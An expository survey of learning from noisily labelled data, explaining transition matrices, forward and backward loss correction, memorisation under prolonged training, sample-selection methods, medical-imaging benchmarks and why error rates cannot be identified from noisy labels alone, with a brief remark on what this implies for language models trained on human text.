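# Learning true labels from noisy annotators, and what it implies for models trained on human text

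## What a classifier learns from labels that are sometimes wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, it learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled, sometimes incorrectly. Expert labelling is too expensive for large modern datasets, so researchers often pay non-experts to label the data, or label each image with the keyword that retrieved it from a search engine. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) points out that both shortcuts put wrong labels into the training data. Label-noise learning is the branch of machine learning that studies what a classifier learns from such data and when it can still learn to classify correctly. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird posed the two-class version of the problem in 1988, and later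 work extended it to many classes and more realistic kinds of error.

Each item x has a clean label Y, which is the correct one, and a noisy label Ỹ, which is the one an annotator gave. Of the two, the learner sees only Ỹ, which is called noisy even when it is correct. The clean posterior η(x) lists the probability of each true label given the item. More than one label can have a nonzero probability, even though each item has a single correct label, because the learner works from a description of the item that may fit several labels. For example, two photographs can be equally blurred and dark while one shows a cat and the other a dog. The noisy posterior η̃(x), or annotator distribution, lists the probability that annotators would give the item each label.

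A classifier trained on labelled data could therefore end up matching either of two targets, η or η̃. Its users nearly always want η.

### Why ordinary training converges to the annotators

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each training item the classifier outputs a probability p̂ for every class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label in the data. When the data hold noisy labels, that label is Ỹ. Over unlimited data, the average loss on an item x is

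−Σⱼ η̃ⱼ log p̂ⱼ = H(η̃) + KL(η̃ ‖ p̂).

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) uses this split in its analysis. The first term, the entropy H, measures how much the annotators' answers vary and does not depend on p̂. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the annotators'. It is zero when p̂ = η̃ and positive otherwise. The expression does not include the clean label, and the loss is lowest when the classifier reproduces the annotator distribution.

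Suppose a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, but only 46 in 100 annotators would label it "true". Measured against the annotators' labels, a classifier that outputs 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.730 (in natural logarithms), while one that outputs 0.46 has a loss of about 0.690. Training therefore moves the output away from the correct probability and towards 0.46, and more data brings it closer to 0.46. Patrini and colleagues describe a network trained without any correction as a predictor of noisy labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) gives η̃, the probability of the noisy label, as the exact optimum of uncorrected training.

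The argument assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent η̃, and an optimiser that finds the minimum. With finite data, a large network can instead memorise the single label given for each item and become nearly certain of it, even when that label is wrong. Feng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every possible item appears in training once, with one label. In that case, the memorising network's accuracy falls to roughly that of the annotators, and its confidence goes to 100% on every item.

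Language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, are also trained with cross-entropy. Their training data is mostly text that people wrote, and an assertion in that text is like an annotator's label, because a person produced it and it may be false. If the argument about classifiers carries over, a model trained on unlimited text would learn how people tend to answer a question, and the true answer would matter only to the extent that it influenced what they wrote. Experiments are needed to show how far the argument carries over.

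### Describing the errors

To say anything precise about the gap between η and η̃ one needs a description of how annotators err. The usual one is the transition matrix T, a table with the true class in rows and the observed label in columns. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of true class i receives the label j, so each row sums to one. Adding up the routes by which an item can come to carry label j gives η̃ⱼ = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ ηᵢ, or in matrix form

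η̃ = Tᵀη.

Some papers, such as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), swap the rows and columns, so the transpose sign disappears.

Researchers distinguish kinds of noise by what T may depend on. Under symmetric noise, an annotator errs with the same probability δ on every class, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability δ/(K − 1). Under class-conditional noise, the error rates differ between classes but are the same for every item in a class. This assumption suits classes that are themselves hard to tell apart. Patrini and colleagues give the example of dog breeds, which a non-expert may confuse in any photograph.

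Under instance-dependent noise, the error rates also vary with the item, so T becomes T(x) and the relation above holds separately for each x. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, illustrate this with a photograph of a dog whose contrast is reduced until the fur and snout disappear and the outline could be a black cat's. "Cat" is a likely mistake for this version and an unlikely one for the original, although the true class is the same. Most of the theory nonetheless assumes class-conditional noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* calls this assumption standard and adds that it has worked in practice even where the noise varied between items. Human errors do vary between items, so the assumption is best treated as a convenient simplification.

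Another common condition in the field is that T is diagonally dominant, meaning that for every true class, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one (Tᵢᵢ > Tᵢⱼ for all j ≠ i). Linear algebra uses the same name for a stricter condition, which compares the diagonal entry with the sum of the others. The condition used here is weak when there are many classes. For example, annotators who are right 40% of the time satisfy it if they split their errors evenly between two wrong labels.

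With two classes, this condition requires both error rates to be below one half. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) requires only that the two rates sum to less than one. Annotators who reject 60% of true claims and accept 10% of false ones meet this weaker condition, even though they would label a certainly true claim "false" more often than not.

### An example with numbers

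Suppose raters judge claims to be true or false. They call a true claim false 30% of the time and a false claim true 10% of the time, whatever the claim. They are cautious, in other words, and more reluctant to accept than to reject. Their transition matrix is:

| | Rater answers "true" | Rater answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Claim is false | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the two-class case it is simplest to let η and η̃ stand for the probability of "true" alone. Then η̃ = 0.7η + 0.1(1 − η), which simplifies to

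η̃ = 0.1 + 0.6η.

Suppose 100 claims look the same to the learner and 60 of them are true, so η = 0.6. Raters accept 42 of the 60 true claims and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 46 of the 100 labels are "true" and η̃ = 0.46. A classifier that has learned η̃ perfectly rejects all 100 claims because 0.46 is below one half, even though most of them are true.

| Probability the claim is true (η) | Share of raters answering "true" (η̃) | Classifier's answer | Best answer |
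|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | false | false |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | false | false |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | false | true |
| 0.65 | 0.49 | false | true |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | true | true |
| 1 | 0.70 | true | true |

The classifier answers "true" only when η̃ passes 1/2, which happens when η passes 2/3. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with error rate ρ₊ on true claims and ρ₋ on false ones, the best classifier for the noisy data puts its cut-off on η at (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which here is 0.4/0.6. The classifier therefore gives the wrong answer for every claim with η between 1/2 and 2/3, and more raters of the same kind would not help.

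The resulting increase in error depends on how many claims fall in that band. Rejecting a claim with η = 0.6 is wrong 60% of the time, while accepting it would be wrong 40% of the time. If claims were spread evenly over all values of η, a sixth of them would fall in the band, and the overall error rate would rise from 25% to about 27.8%. The increase would be larger in a collection made up mostly of contested claims.

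The damage here comes more from the errors being lopsided than from how many there are. If the raters instead mislabeled 20% of true claims and 20% of false claims, and half the claims were true, the total number of wrong labels would be the same as before. But η̃ would equal 0.2 + 0.6η, which crosses 1/2 exactly where η does, so the noise wouldn't change the classifier's answer on any claim.

### Three things one might want to recover

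"Learning the truth from noisy labels" can refer to three goals, and a method may achieve one but not another. The easiest is for the classifier to pick the class that η ranks highest for each item. A harder goal is for it to output the correct probabilities, η itself. The hardest is to find the true label of each training item, including those the annotators got wrong.

**The most likely label.** Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that when each item determines its true class, so that η contains only zeros and ones, the most likely noisy label is the true class exactly when T(x) is diagonally dominant for every item. This holds even if the noise depends on the item. In the running example, a claim that is certainly true has η̃ = 0.7 and one that is certainly false has η̃ = 0.1, so both are on the correct side of 1/2.

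The guarantee weakens once true labels are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most likely label stays the most likely under noise, for every possible clean distribution, only if the noise is symmetric at each item. The noise rate may differ between items, but at any one item the errors may not favour one class over another. When one class is only slightly more likely than the others, even a small bias in the errors can change which class is most likely. Outside special cases, the best classifier for contaminated data is therefore not the best one for clean data, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out for two classes.

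A classifier can, however, tolerate a great deal of symmetric noise. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) derives the limit for unlimited data, without needing to know the noise rate. Zhu and colleagues checked the theory by flipping labels at random and training without correcting for the noise. Accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until half the labels were wrong in a two-class problem, or 90% in a ten-class problem with handwritten digits, and collapsed beyond those points.

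*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that η̃ rises strictly with η even when raters mislabel one of the two classes more often than the other, so ranking claims by η̃ puts them in the correct order. The classifier in the example makes mistakes only because it cuts that ranking at 0.5. The paper's formula for the proper cut-off on η̃, (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, gives 0.4, which corrects every wrong answer. Finding this cut-off requires some knowledge of the raters that the labels alone do not provide.

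Even symmetric noise distorts the probabilities a classifier learns. With 20% errors on both sides, a certainly true claim scores 0.8 and a certainly false one 0.2, so the classifier picks the right class with the wrong confidence. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the many-class version, for noise in which a wrong label i appears with the same probability eᵢ whatever the true class. The learned probability of class i is then (1 − Σⱼeⱼ)ηᵢ + eᵢ, where ηᵢ is the true probability of that class. With e = 0.1 for "true" and 0.3 for "false", the learned probability that a claim is true is 0.1 + 0.6η, which equals η only at η = 0.25. At any other value, it is wrong to read the output as the chance that the claim is true, and the error is large for claims the raters find easy.

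A noisy distribution can also be closer to the clean one overall but preserve the top class less well. Zhu and colleagues compare two noisy versions of the clean posterior (0.05, 0.70, 0.25). By Kullback–Leibler divergence, (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) is much closer to it than (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), which swaps the two minor classes. By their measure of how well the top class is preserved, however, the swapped version is slightly better. Someone who needs only a decision may therefore reasonably prefer a different method from someone who needs calibrated probabilities. If T is known, the clean probabilities can usually be recovered by inverting η̃ = Tᵀη.

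**The label of each training item.** Suppose now that both η and T are known exactly. The probability that a particular item belongs to class i, given that its annotator answered j, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y = i | Ỹ = j, x) = Tᵢⱼηᵢ / Σₖ Tₖⱼηₖ.

Feng and colleagues call this the reverse posterior. If a rater calls a claim with η = 0.6 false, the chance that the claim is true is 0.18/0.54, or one in three, so the rater was probably right. If η = 0.9, the chance is 0.27/0.36, or three in four, so the rater was probably wrong. After a "false" answer, the claim is more likely true than false when η is above 0.75.

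The best rule still mislabels 22% of claims with η = 0.6, even when everything about the raters and the probabilities is known. A single noisy answer does not contain enough information to do better.

Researchers now study the detection of wrong labels as a separate problem, as in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), although many detection methods were developed as parts of procedures for training classifiers. Replacing labels wholesale is risky because any one correction may be wrong. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) instead uses the reverse posterior to adjust the classifier's scores in selected cases of disagreement, without changing the recorded labels.

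## Correcting for annotator errors when the error rates are known

Someone who knows T, for example because experts have relabelled a sample of the data, can use it to infer what is probably true from what annotators would answer. (The next section covers estimating T without any clean labels.) The standard methods apply T at different points: to the outputs of a finished classifier, to the loss on each label, or to the classifier's predictions before the loss compares them with the label. With unlimited data, all of them give the same classifier. With realistic amounts of data, a large network can cancel the correction by memorising individual labels, and methods with much weaker theoretical support often do better.

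### Correcting the outputs after training

The simplest method leaves training alone. The classifier learns η̃ from the noisy labels in the ordinary way, and the correction comes only when it makes a prediction. Since η̃ = Tᵀη, the clean posterior is η = (Tᵀ)⁻¹η̃ whenever T has an inverse. For the cautious raters of the running example, who reject 30% of true claims and accept 10% of false ones, this becomes

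η = (η̃ − 0.1)/0.6.

An output of 0.46 turns into 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, and the classifier now accepts a claim that it would otherwise have rejected.

Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, argue that nothing more is necessary and that people can keep using standard training software. They also point out that the formula can return values that are not probabilities. In the example, the true η̃ always lies between 0.1 and 0.7, but a trained classifier can still output 0.05 or 0.95, for which the formula returns −0.08 or 1.42. Outputs this extreme are common because neural networks tend to be overconfident, a problem that Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama raise for methods that rely on an estimate of η̃.

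Zhang, Lee and Agarwal avoid this problem by not treating the corrected numbers as probabilities. Their classifier picks the class with the highest corrected score. In the example, this means accepting a claim when η̃ is above 0.4, the same cut-off that Menon and colleagues derived. When some mistakes are worse than others, the same trained classifier can be used with a different cut-off. If accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, the best rule accepts only when η is above 0.75, which corresponds to an η̃ of 0.55.

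### Backward correction

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues instead changed the loss for two-class problems so that, averaged over the raters' mistakes, it equals the loss that clean labels would have given. Patrini and colleagues extended this to many classes. The method is called backward correction because it multiplies the losses by T⁻¹, which reverses the step from true class to observed label.

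Write ℓ(true) = −log p̂ for the ordinary loss when the label is "true", and ℓ(false) = −log(1 − p̂) when it is "false". Inverting the raters' T gives these replacements:

| Rater's answer | Corrected loss |
|---|---|
| "true" | 1.5 ℓ(true) − 0.5 ℓ(false) |
| "false" | −0.17 ℓ(true) + 1.17 ℓ(false) |

These raters are reluctant to accept claims, so an acceptance is strong evidence and gets a weight of 1.5. Among claims with η = 0.6, raters answer "true" 46% of the time and "false" 54%. Averaging the two rows in those proportions (using the exact weights −1/6 and 7/6) gives 0.6 ℓ(true) + 0.4 ℓ(false), which is the average loss under clean labels and is lowest at p̂ = 0.6.

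The negative weights cause problems when the average runs over few labels. Suppose the network has seen one claim with one label, "true". At p̂ = 0.99 the corrected loss is about −2.29, and training can lower it without limit by pushing p̂ towards 1. Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis for this reason. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix (a table that describes raters who never err) before inverting it, which makes the weights smaller but the correction incomplete.

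### Forward correction

Forward correction does not require inverting T. The network outputs p̂, its estimate of the clean probabilities. During training, the method multiplies p̂ by Tᵀ to predict the raters' answers. When a rater gives label j, the loss is −log (Tᵀp̂)ⱼ. After training, one uses p̂ directly, without T.

In the example, the loss is −log(0.1 + 0.6p̂) for a "true" label and −log(0.9 − 0.6p̂) for a "false" one. Over many claims with 46% "true" labels, the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of "true" labels, 0.1 + 0.6p̂, equals 0.46, so p̂ = 0.6. The loss is never negative, since 0.1 + 0.6p̂ and 0.9 − 0.6p̂ are probabilities.

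### The consistency theorems

Patrini and colleagues prove that both corrections are consistent, meaning that with enough noisy data they converge to the best classifier for clean data. The theorem for backward correction holds for any loss, provided T is invertible. For every item and every possible prediction, the average corrected loss on noisy labels equals the average ordinary loss on clean ones. This follows because, if the true class is i, the expected corrected loss is row i of T multiplied by T⁻¹ℓ, which equals ℓᵢ, the ordinary loss for class i.

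Forward correction needs an invertible T and also a proper loss, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Cross-entropy and squared error are proper. Absolute error is not, because for a claim with η = 0.6 its expected value is lowest at a prediction of 1. The result is also weaker than for backward correction, because only the location of the minimum is the same as with clean labels. At p̂ = 0.6, for example, the average loss is 0.673 with clean labels and 0.690 with forward correction.

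This difference matters if the model is too simple to represent η. Backward correction still favours the best predictions the model can make, because it reproduces the clean loss for every prediction. Forward correction has a guarantee only when the model is rich enough to reach the minimum. For post-hoc inversion, the theorem of Zhang, Lee and Agarwal requires the estimate of η̃ to converge to the true η̃.

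Invertibility is a mild condition, and T need not be diagonally dominant. If raters called every true claim false and every false claim true, T would still be invertible, and someone who knew this could reverse their answers. With two classes, T is invertible unless the two error rates sum to one, which means that raters accept false claims exactly as often as true ones. The assumption that the noise is class-conditional, so that the same T applies to every item, is more demanding.

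Even when all the conditions hold, correction may improve accuracy only slightly. Feng and colleagues show that the gain comes only from items whose most likely noisy label differs from their most likely true label. In the running example, these are the claims with η between 1/2 and 2/3. Under symmetric noise there are no such items, so correction improves the probabilities without changing which label is most likely.

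### When T is nearly singular

Even when T has an inverse, it can be close to singular, meaning close to a matrix with no inverse. This happens when annotators respond to different true classes in almost the same way. Suppose a second group of raters accepts 50% of true claims and 45% of false ones. For this group η̃ = 0.45 + 0.05η, and recovering η means dividing by 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the classifier's estimate of η̃ becomes an error of 0.2 in η. In backward correction, the loss on a "true" label becomes 11 ℓ(true) − 10 ℓ(false), so a single label can greatly change the training loss in either direction.

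Estimating η therefore requires more data. The table gives the number of labels on similar claims needed to estimate η = 0.6 with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.05.

| Source of labels | η̃ when η = 0.6 | Factor by which errors in η̃ grow | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.60 | 1 | 96 |
| Cautious raters | 0.46 | 1.67 | 276 |
| Nearly uninformative raters | 0.48 | 20 | about 40,000 |

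The third row's η̃ is closer to 0.6 than the second row's, but the raters in the third row are far less useful. A rater's usefulness depends on how much their answers change between true and false claims.

Zhang, Lee and Agarwal prove a general version. In the two-class case, the error rate of their corrected classifier exceeds the best possible error rate by at most 2‖T⁻¹‖ times the average error in the estimate of η̃. Here ‖T⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which T⁻¹ can stretch a vector, which is about 1.7 for the cautious raters and 20 for the uninformative ones. They report that their experiments also support the prediction that a nearly singular T requires more data.

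Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using information theory. They prove that a noisy label never gives a learner more information about the clean posterior than a clean label would. Knowing T allows an unbiased correction but can't restore the information lost to the raters' errors.

### Early results with a known T

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections by corrupting the labels of standard datasets with a T they chose themselves, so they knew it exactly. The errors imitated plausible confusions. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they changed 3s to 8s and 7s to 1s with a fixed probability. In CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, they changed some cat labels to dog, some dog labels to cat, and some truck labels to automobile. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes in groups of five, they changed some labels in every class to the next class in its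 group. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, they flipped one label much more often than the other.

The percentages below are accuracies on clean test data. The noise rate is the share of labels flipped in the affected classes.

| Dataset | Noise rate | No added noise | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
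| IMDB (word-embedding model) | 40% | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 60% | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |

At a 60% noise rate, most labels in the affected classes are wrong, and T is no longer diagonally dominant. The noise affects half of the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy without correction is close to 50% on both, as expected if the classifier has learned the annotators' most likely answer. Forward correction with the true T recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Backward correction usually does worse. In theory both reach the same optimum, so Patrini and colleagues suspect a numerical cause. The CIFAR figures come from single runs.

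The benefit was much smaller with real errors. Clothing1M is a collection of a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong. Patrini and colleagues measured T directly from the part of the collection that has both curated and noisy labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%. One likely explanation for the small gain is that a single T cannot describe errors that differ from photograph to photograph. The noisy images were mainly useful for pretraining before training on a small amount of clean data. Training on only the 50,000 images with clean labels gave 75.19%, while starting from the forward-corrected network and then training on those images gave 80.38%.

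### What happens when the exact T is supplied and training continues

Forward correction has often performed worse than less principled methods in later comparisons, and researchers mostly blamed errors in estimating T. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026 by giving forward correction the exact T on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They removed the extra techniques usually used with such methods and trained for 800 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images) instead of their usual 120.

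Early in training, test accuracy under forward correction peaked higher than under uncorrected training, and the advantage was larger on CIFAR-100. By the end of training, it had fallen to the level of the uncorrected baseline. Errors in T can't explain this decline, because T was exact.

The paper shows the 800-epoch runs as curves. It also has a table of accuracies on the same datasets at symmetric noise rates from 20% to 90%. In that table, forward correction is barely different from uncorrected training. The table does not show whether T was exact in those runs.

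| Dataset | Method | 20% noise | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uncorrected | 62.0 | 46.7 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Forward correction | 61.5 | 46.6 | 19.9 | 10.2 |

With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where labels move between similar classes, forward correction reached 87.2% against 85.0%.

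These results conflict less with those of Patrini and colleagues than they first appear to. Patrini and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for only 120 or 150 epochs, and their most striking gains came from noise that changed the most likely label. Symmetric noise leaves that label unchanged, so there was less for a correction to fix. However, they expected that optimising the corrected loss would help networks trained on limited data, and that advantage disappeared with prolonged training.

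### Why a single label pushes the prediction to certainty

The consistency theorems describe the average loss over all the labels that annotators might give. A training set usually has one label per item, and a large network can fit each item separately. For a single item with label j, the forward-corrected loss is

−log Σₖ Tₖⱼ p̂ₖ.

The sum is a weighted average of the entries in column j of T, with the predicted probabilities as weights, so it is greatest when all the weight is on the largest entry. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives probability 1 to the class whose items are most likely to receive the label j.

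With the cautious raters, the column for "true" contains 0.7 and 0.1, so a claim with one "true" label ends at p̂ = 1. The column for "false" contains 0.3 and 0.9, so a claim with one "false" label ends at p̂ = 0. This calculation doesn't use the clean probability η = 0.6, and the network copies the raters' labels as it would without correction.

The inversion formula gives the same result. If several raters judge the same claim and a share f of them answer "true", the forward-corrected loss is lowest at p̂ = (f − 0.1)/0.6, cut off at 0 and 1. With ten raters and five "true" answers, this is 0.67. With one rater, f is either 1 or 0, so the formula gives 1.5 or −0.17, which is cut off to 1 or 0, meaning complete certainty.

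Feng and colleagues also examine how training gets there. Each step of forward correction moves the prediction towards the reverse posterior, but with the network's current p̂ in place of η. At first this improves on ordinary training. For a claim with p̂ = 0.6 and the label "false", ordinary training pulls the prediction towards 0, while forward correction pulls it towards 1/3, the correct probability after one such answer. But every pass over the data counts the same rater's answer as new evidence. When the network reaches 1/3 and sees the label again, Bayes' rule gives a new target of 1/7, and after that 1/19.

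Memorising raters' answers makes the network less accurate on new claims. Suppose a new claim looks like one from the training set, with η = 0.6, and the network repeats the single rater's answer it memorised. The network is right with probability 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 49%. A classifier that had learned η would accept the claim and be right 60% of the time.

Under symmetric noise, the largest entry in each column of T is on the diagonal. The memorising network then gives the recorded label whether or not anyone applied forward correction, which accounts for the two curves meeting at the end of training. With lopsided noise the end points can differ, and correction can even make a class disappear. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a three-class T:

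| True class | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The correct label is the most likely one in every row, but the largest entries in the three columns belong to bird, bird and dog. The network that minimises the corrected loss therefore answers "bird" for items labelled "dog" and "dog" for items labelled "cat", and never answers "cat". If the three classes are equally common, it is right about 43% of the time, against 41% for a network that copies the labels. Compared with copying, accuracy rises from 50% to 95% on birds and falls from 34% to zero on cats.

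Real training may not reach this minimum. The gradient nearly vanishes whenever a network assigns almost all its probability to one class, so a network that has already fitted the recorded label can keep predicting it even though the corrected loss would be lower elsewhere. Feng and colleagues consider this the more common outcome in practice.

### Early learning, and ways to preserve it

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues surprised researchers by showing that standard image networks could memorise randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in the same year that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples first and memorise the exceptions later. This ordering is known as early learning, and it explains the shape of the curves in the exact-T experiment. Early in training, the network's prediction for an item still depends on many similar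 items, which in effect averages their labels, so forward correction works roughly as the theorem describes.

The obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak, which requires recognising the peak without clean labels. Chen et al. (2021), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and Its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, claim to prove that a held-out set with noisy labels is reliable enough for this. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) provide a practical check in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, which compares ten methods and plain cross-entropy on seven medical datasets. They recorded both the accuracy at the epoch chosen with noisy validation labels and the average accuracy over the last five epochs.

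With plain cross-entropy on images of tissue samples, where 50% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, stopping early gave 76.3% and training to the end gave 56.5%. On retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, the figures were 59.4% and 46.4%. But on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays whose labels were extracted automatically from radiologists' reports, stopping early was slightly worse than training to the end, at 34.3% against 37.1%. Noisy validation labels are thus useful but can lead to a worse choice of epoch, perhaps because they share the systematic errors of the training labels.

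Collecting more labels per item addresses the cause more directly. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten and supplied the exact T, the corrected network's accuracy rose steadily towards that of a network trained only on the correctly labelled examples. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

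Another approach is to limit what the network can memorise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Labels Can Induce Good Representations*, found that a network whose design suits the task can learn useful internal features from noisy labels even when its final predictions are poor. Feng and colleagues took their features from a network pretrained without labels, froze them, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They combined forward correction with Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. On CIFAR-10 this gave 85.6% accuracy at 80% noise and 82.5% at 90% noise, compared with 63.3% and 42.9% for forward correction alone.

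Much of that improvement probably comes from the pretrained features, because a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise. With little noise, the fixed features hurt accuracy. At 20% noise, the same method reached 88.1%, while Mixup alone reached 95.6%. On Clothing1M it scored 61.85%, below the 69.03% of uncorrected training, but a version that also trained the features scored 72.24%.

### Sample selection

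The strongest competitors to loss correction try to identify the wrong labels and stop training on them. Most of these sample-selection methods rely on early learning. After a few epochs, examples with wrong labels tend to have a higher loss than examples with correct ones, because they contradict the pattern the network has learned. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each one passes its low-loss examples to the other. DivideMix uses the losses to sort examples into probably clean and probably wrong, then discards the labels of the probably wrong ones and uses their images as unlabelled data.

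In the table from Feng and colleagues, DivideMix reaches 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, compared with 67.4% for Co-teaching and 63.3% for forward correction. DivideMix also leads on Clothing1M, with 74.76%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since DivideMix combines selection with several networks, heavy data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, and loss correction could use these techniques too. Feng and colleagues call their improved versions of forward correction "fully competitive" with sample selection, but this is true only in some settings. The version with frozen features beats DivideMix at 90% noise, 82.5% to 76.0%, but loses at every lower rate of symmetric noise in the table.

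Sample selection has an advantage over forward correction against memorisation because it removes many wrong labels from training, whereas forward correction keeps them all and only changes their effect. Its weakness is that no theorem establishes when a low loss identifies a correct label. The assumption that it does can fail because an error that follows a simple rule is easy to learn and soon has a low loss, while a correct label on an unusual item can have a high one.

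Results on the medical benchmark depend heavily on the kind of label error. The table gives average accuracy over the last five epochs. The first dataset has artificial noise, and the other three have the kind of labels that medical institutions produce. DISC is another method that selects examples and relabels some of the rest, and VolMinNet estimates T while training.

| Method | Tissue samples, 50% artificial noise | Retinal photographs (DRTiD) | Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+) | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) |
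|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cross-entropy | 56.5 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| VolMinNet | 54.0 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |

The selection methods beat uncorrected training by more than 25 points on the artificial noise but did worse than it on all three clinical datasets. Only two methods beat uncorrected training on every clinical dataset. Both restrain memorisation without selecting examples or using T, and one of them was ahead by only 0.3 points on Kaggle DR+.

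Ma and colleagues trace much of the failure to rare classes. In a set of skin-lesion images with 20% artificial noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two uncommon classes early in training, and its accuracy on them was zero. The network had seen so few examples of these classes that their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in other classes. Co-teaching was also given the overall noise rate, which a hospital would rarely know.

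They then modified DISC to use different selection thresholds for rare and common classes, and added measures against early memorisation. Its accuracy at the end of training rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. These were the highest final accuracies on each dataset, but they beat the next best method by only about one point or less.

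## Estimating the error rates when no clean labels are available

Loss correction requires T, and people who buy cheap labels rarely know it. Many researchers therefore try to estimate T from the noisy labels. Noisy labels alone do not determine T, however many there are, so every method also needs either an assumption about the items or a small number of labels from a trusted source.

### Two explanations of the same labels

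Suppose a classifier has learned η̃ perfectly from unlimited data, and the share of raters answering "true" ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across claims. The cautious raters of the running example would produce this range if the claims ran from certainly false to certainly true. Raters who never err would also produce it if the claims' chances of being true ranged from 10% to 70%. With such raters, T is the identity matrix and η equals η̃.

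Both explanations predict the same answers for every claim, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them. They still lead to different decisions, because a claim that 46% of raters accept is probably true if the raters are cautious and probably false if they are perfect. The table includes one of the many explanations that lie between these two.

| Raters | Accept true claims | Accept false claims | Range of η | η when η̃ = 0.46 | Best cut-off on η̃ |
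|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Slightly cautious | 85% | 5% | 0.06 to 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The labels rule out some explanations. Raters who accept only 60% of true claims could not give a claim a 70% acceptance rate. If the raters accept true claims more often than false ones, they must accept at least 70% of true claims and at most 10% of false ones. The best cut-off is halfway between the two rates, so it lies between 35% and 55%. Claims with acceptance rates below 35% are therefore probably false and those above 55% probably true, whatever the raters' exact rates, while the classification of claims in between depends on those rates.

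Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show how to build alternative explanations of the observed labels in two-class problems. They start from the true explanation, redefine one class to include a small share of items from the other, and change the error rates to compensate. The distribution of the observed labels stays exactly the same. The problem is worse if T can differ from item to item, and nearly all the methods below assume that it does not.

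### Anchor points

An anchor point is an item that belongs to one class with certainty. Suppose we know that the data include at least one certainly true claim and one certainly false one, but not which claims these are. This rules out the perfect-rater explanation, which gives no claim more than a 70% chance of being true. It rules out the slightly cautious raters for the same reason, so only the cautious raters remain.

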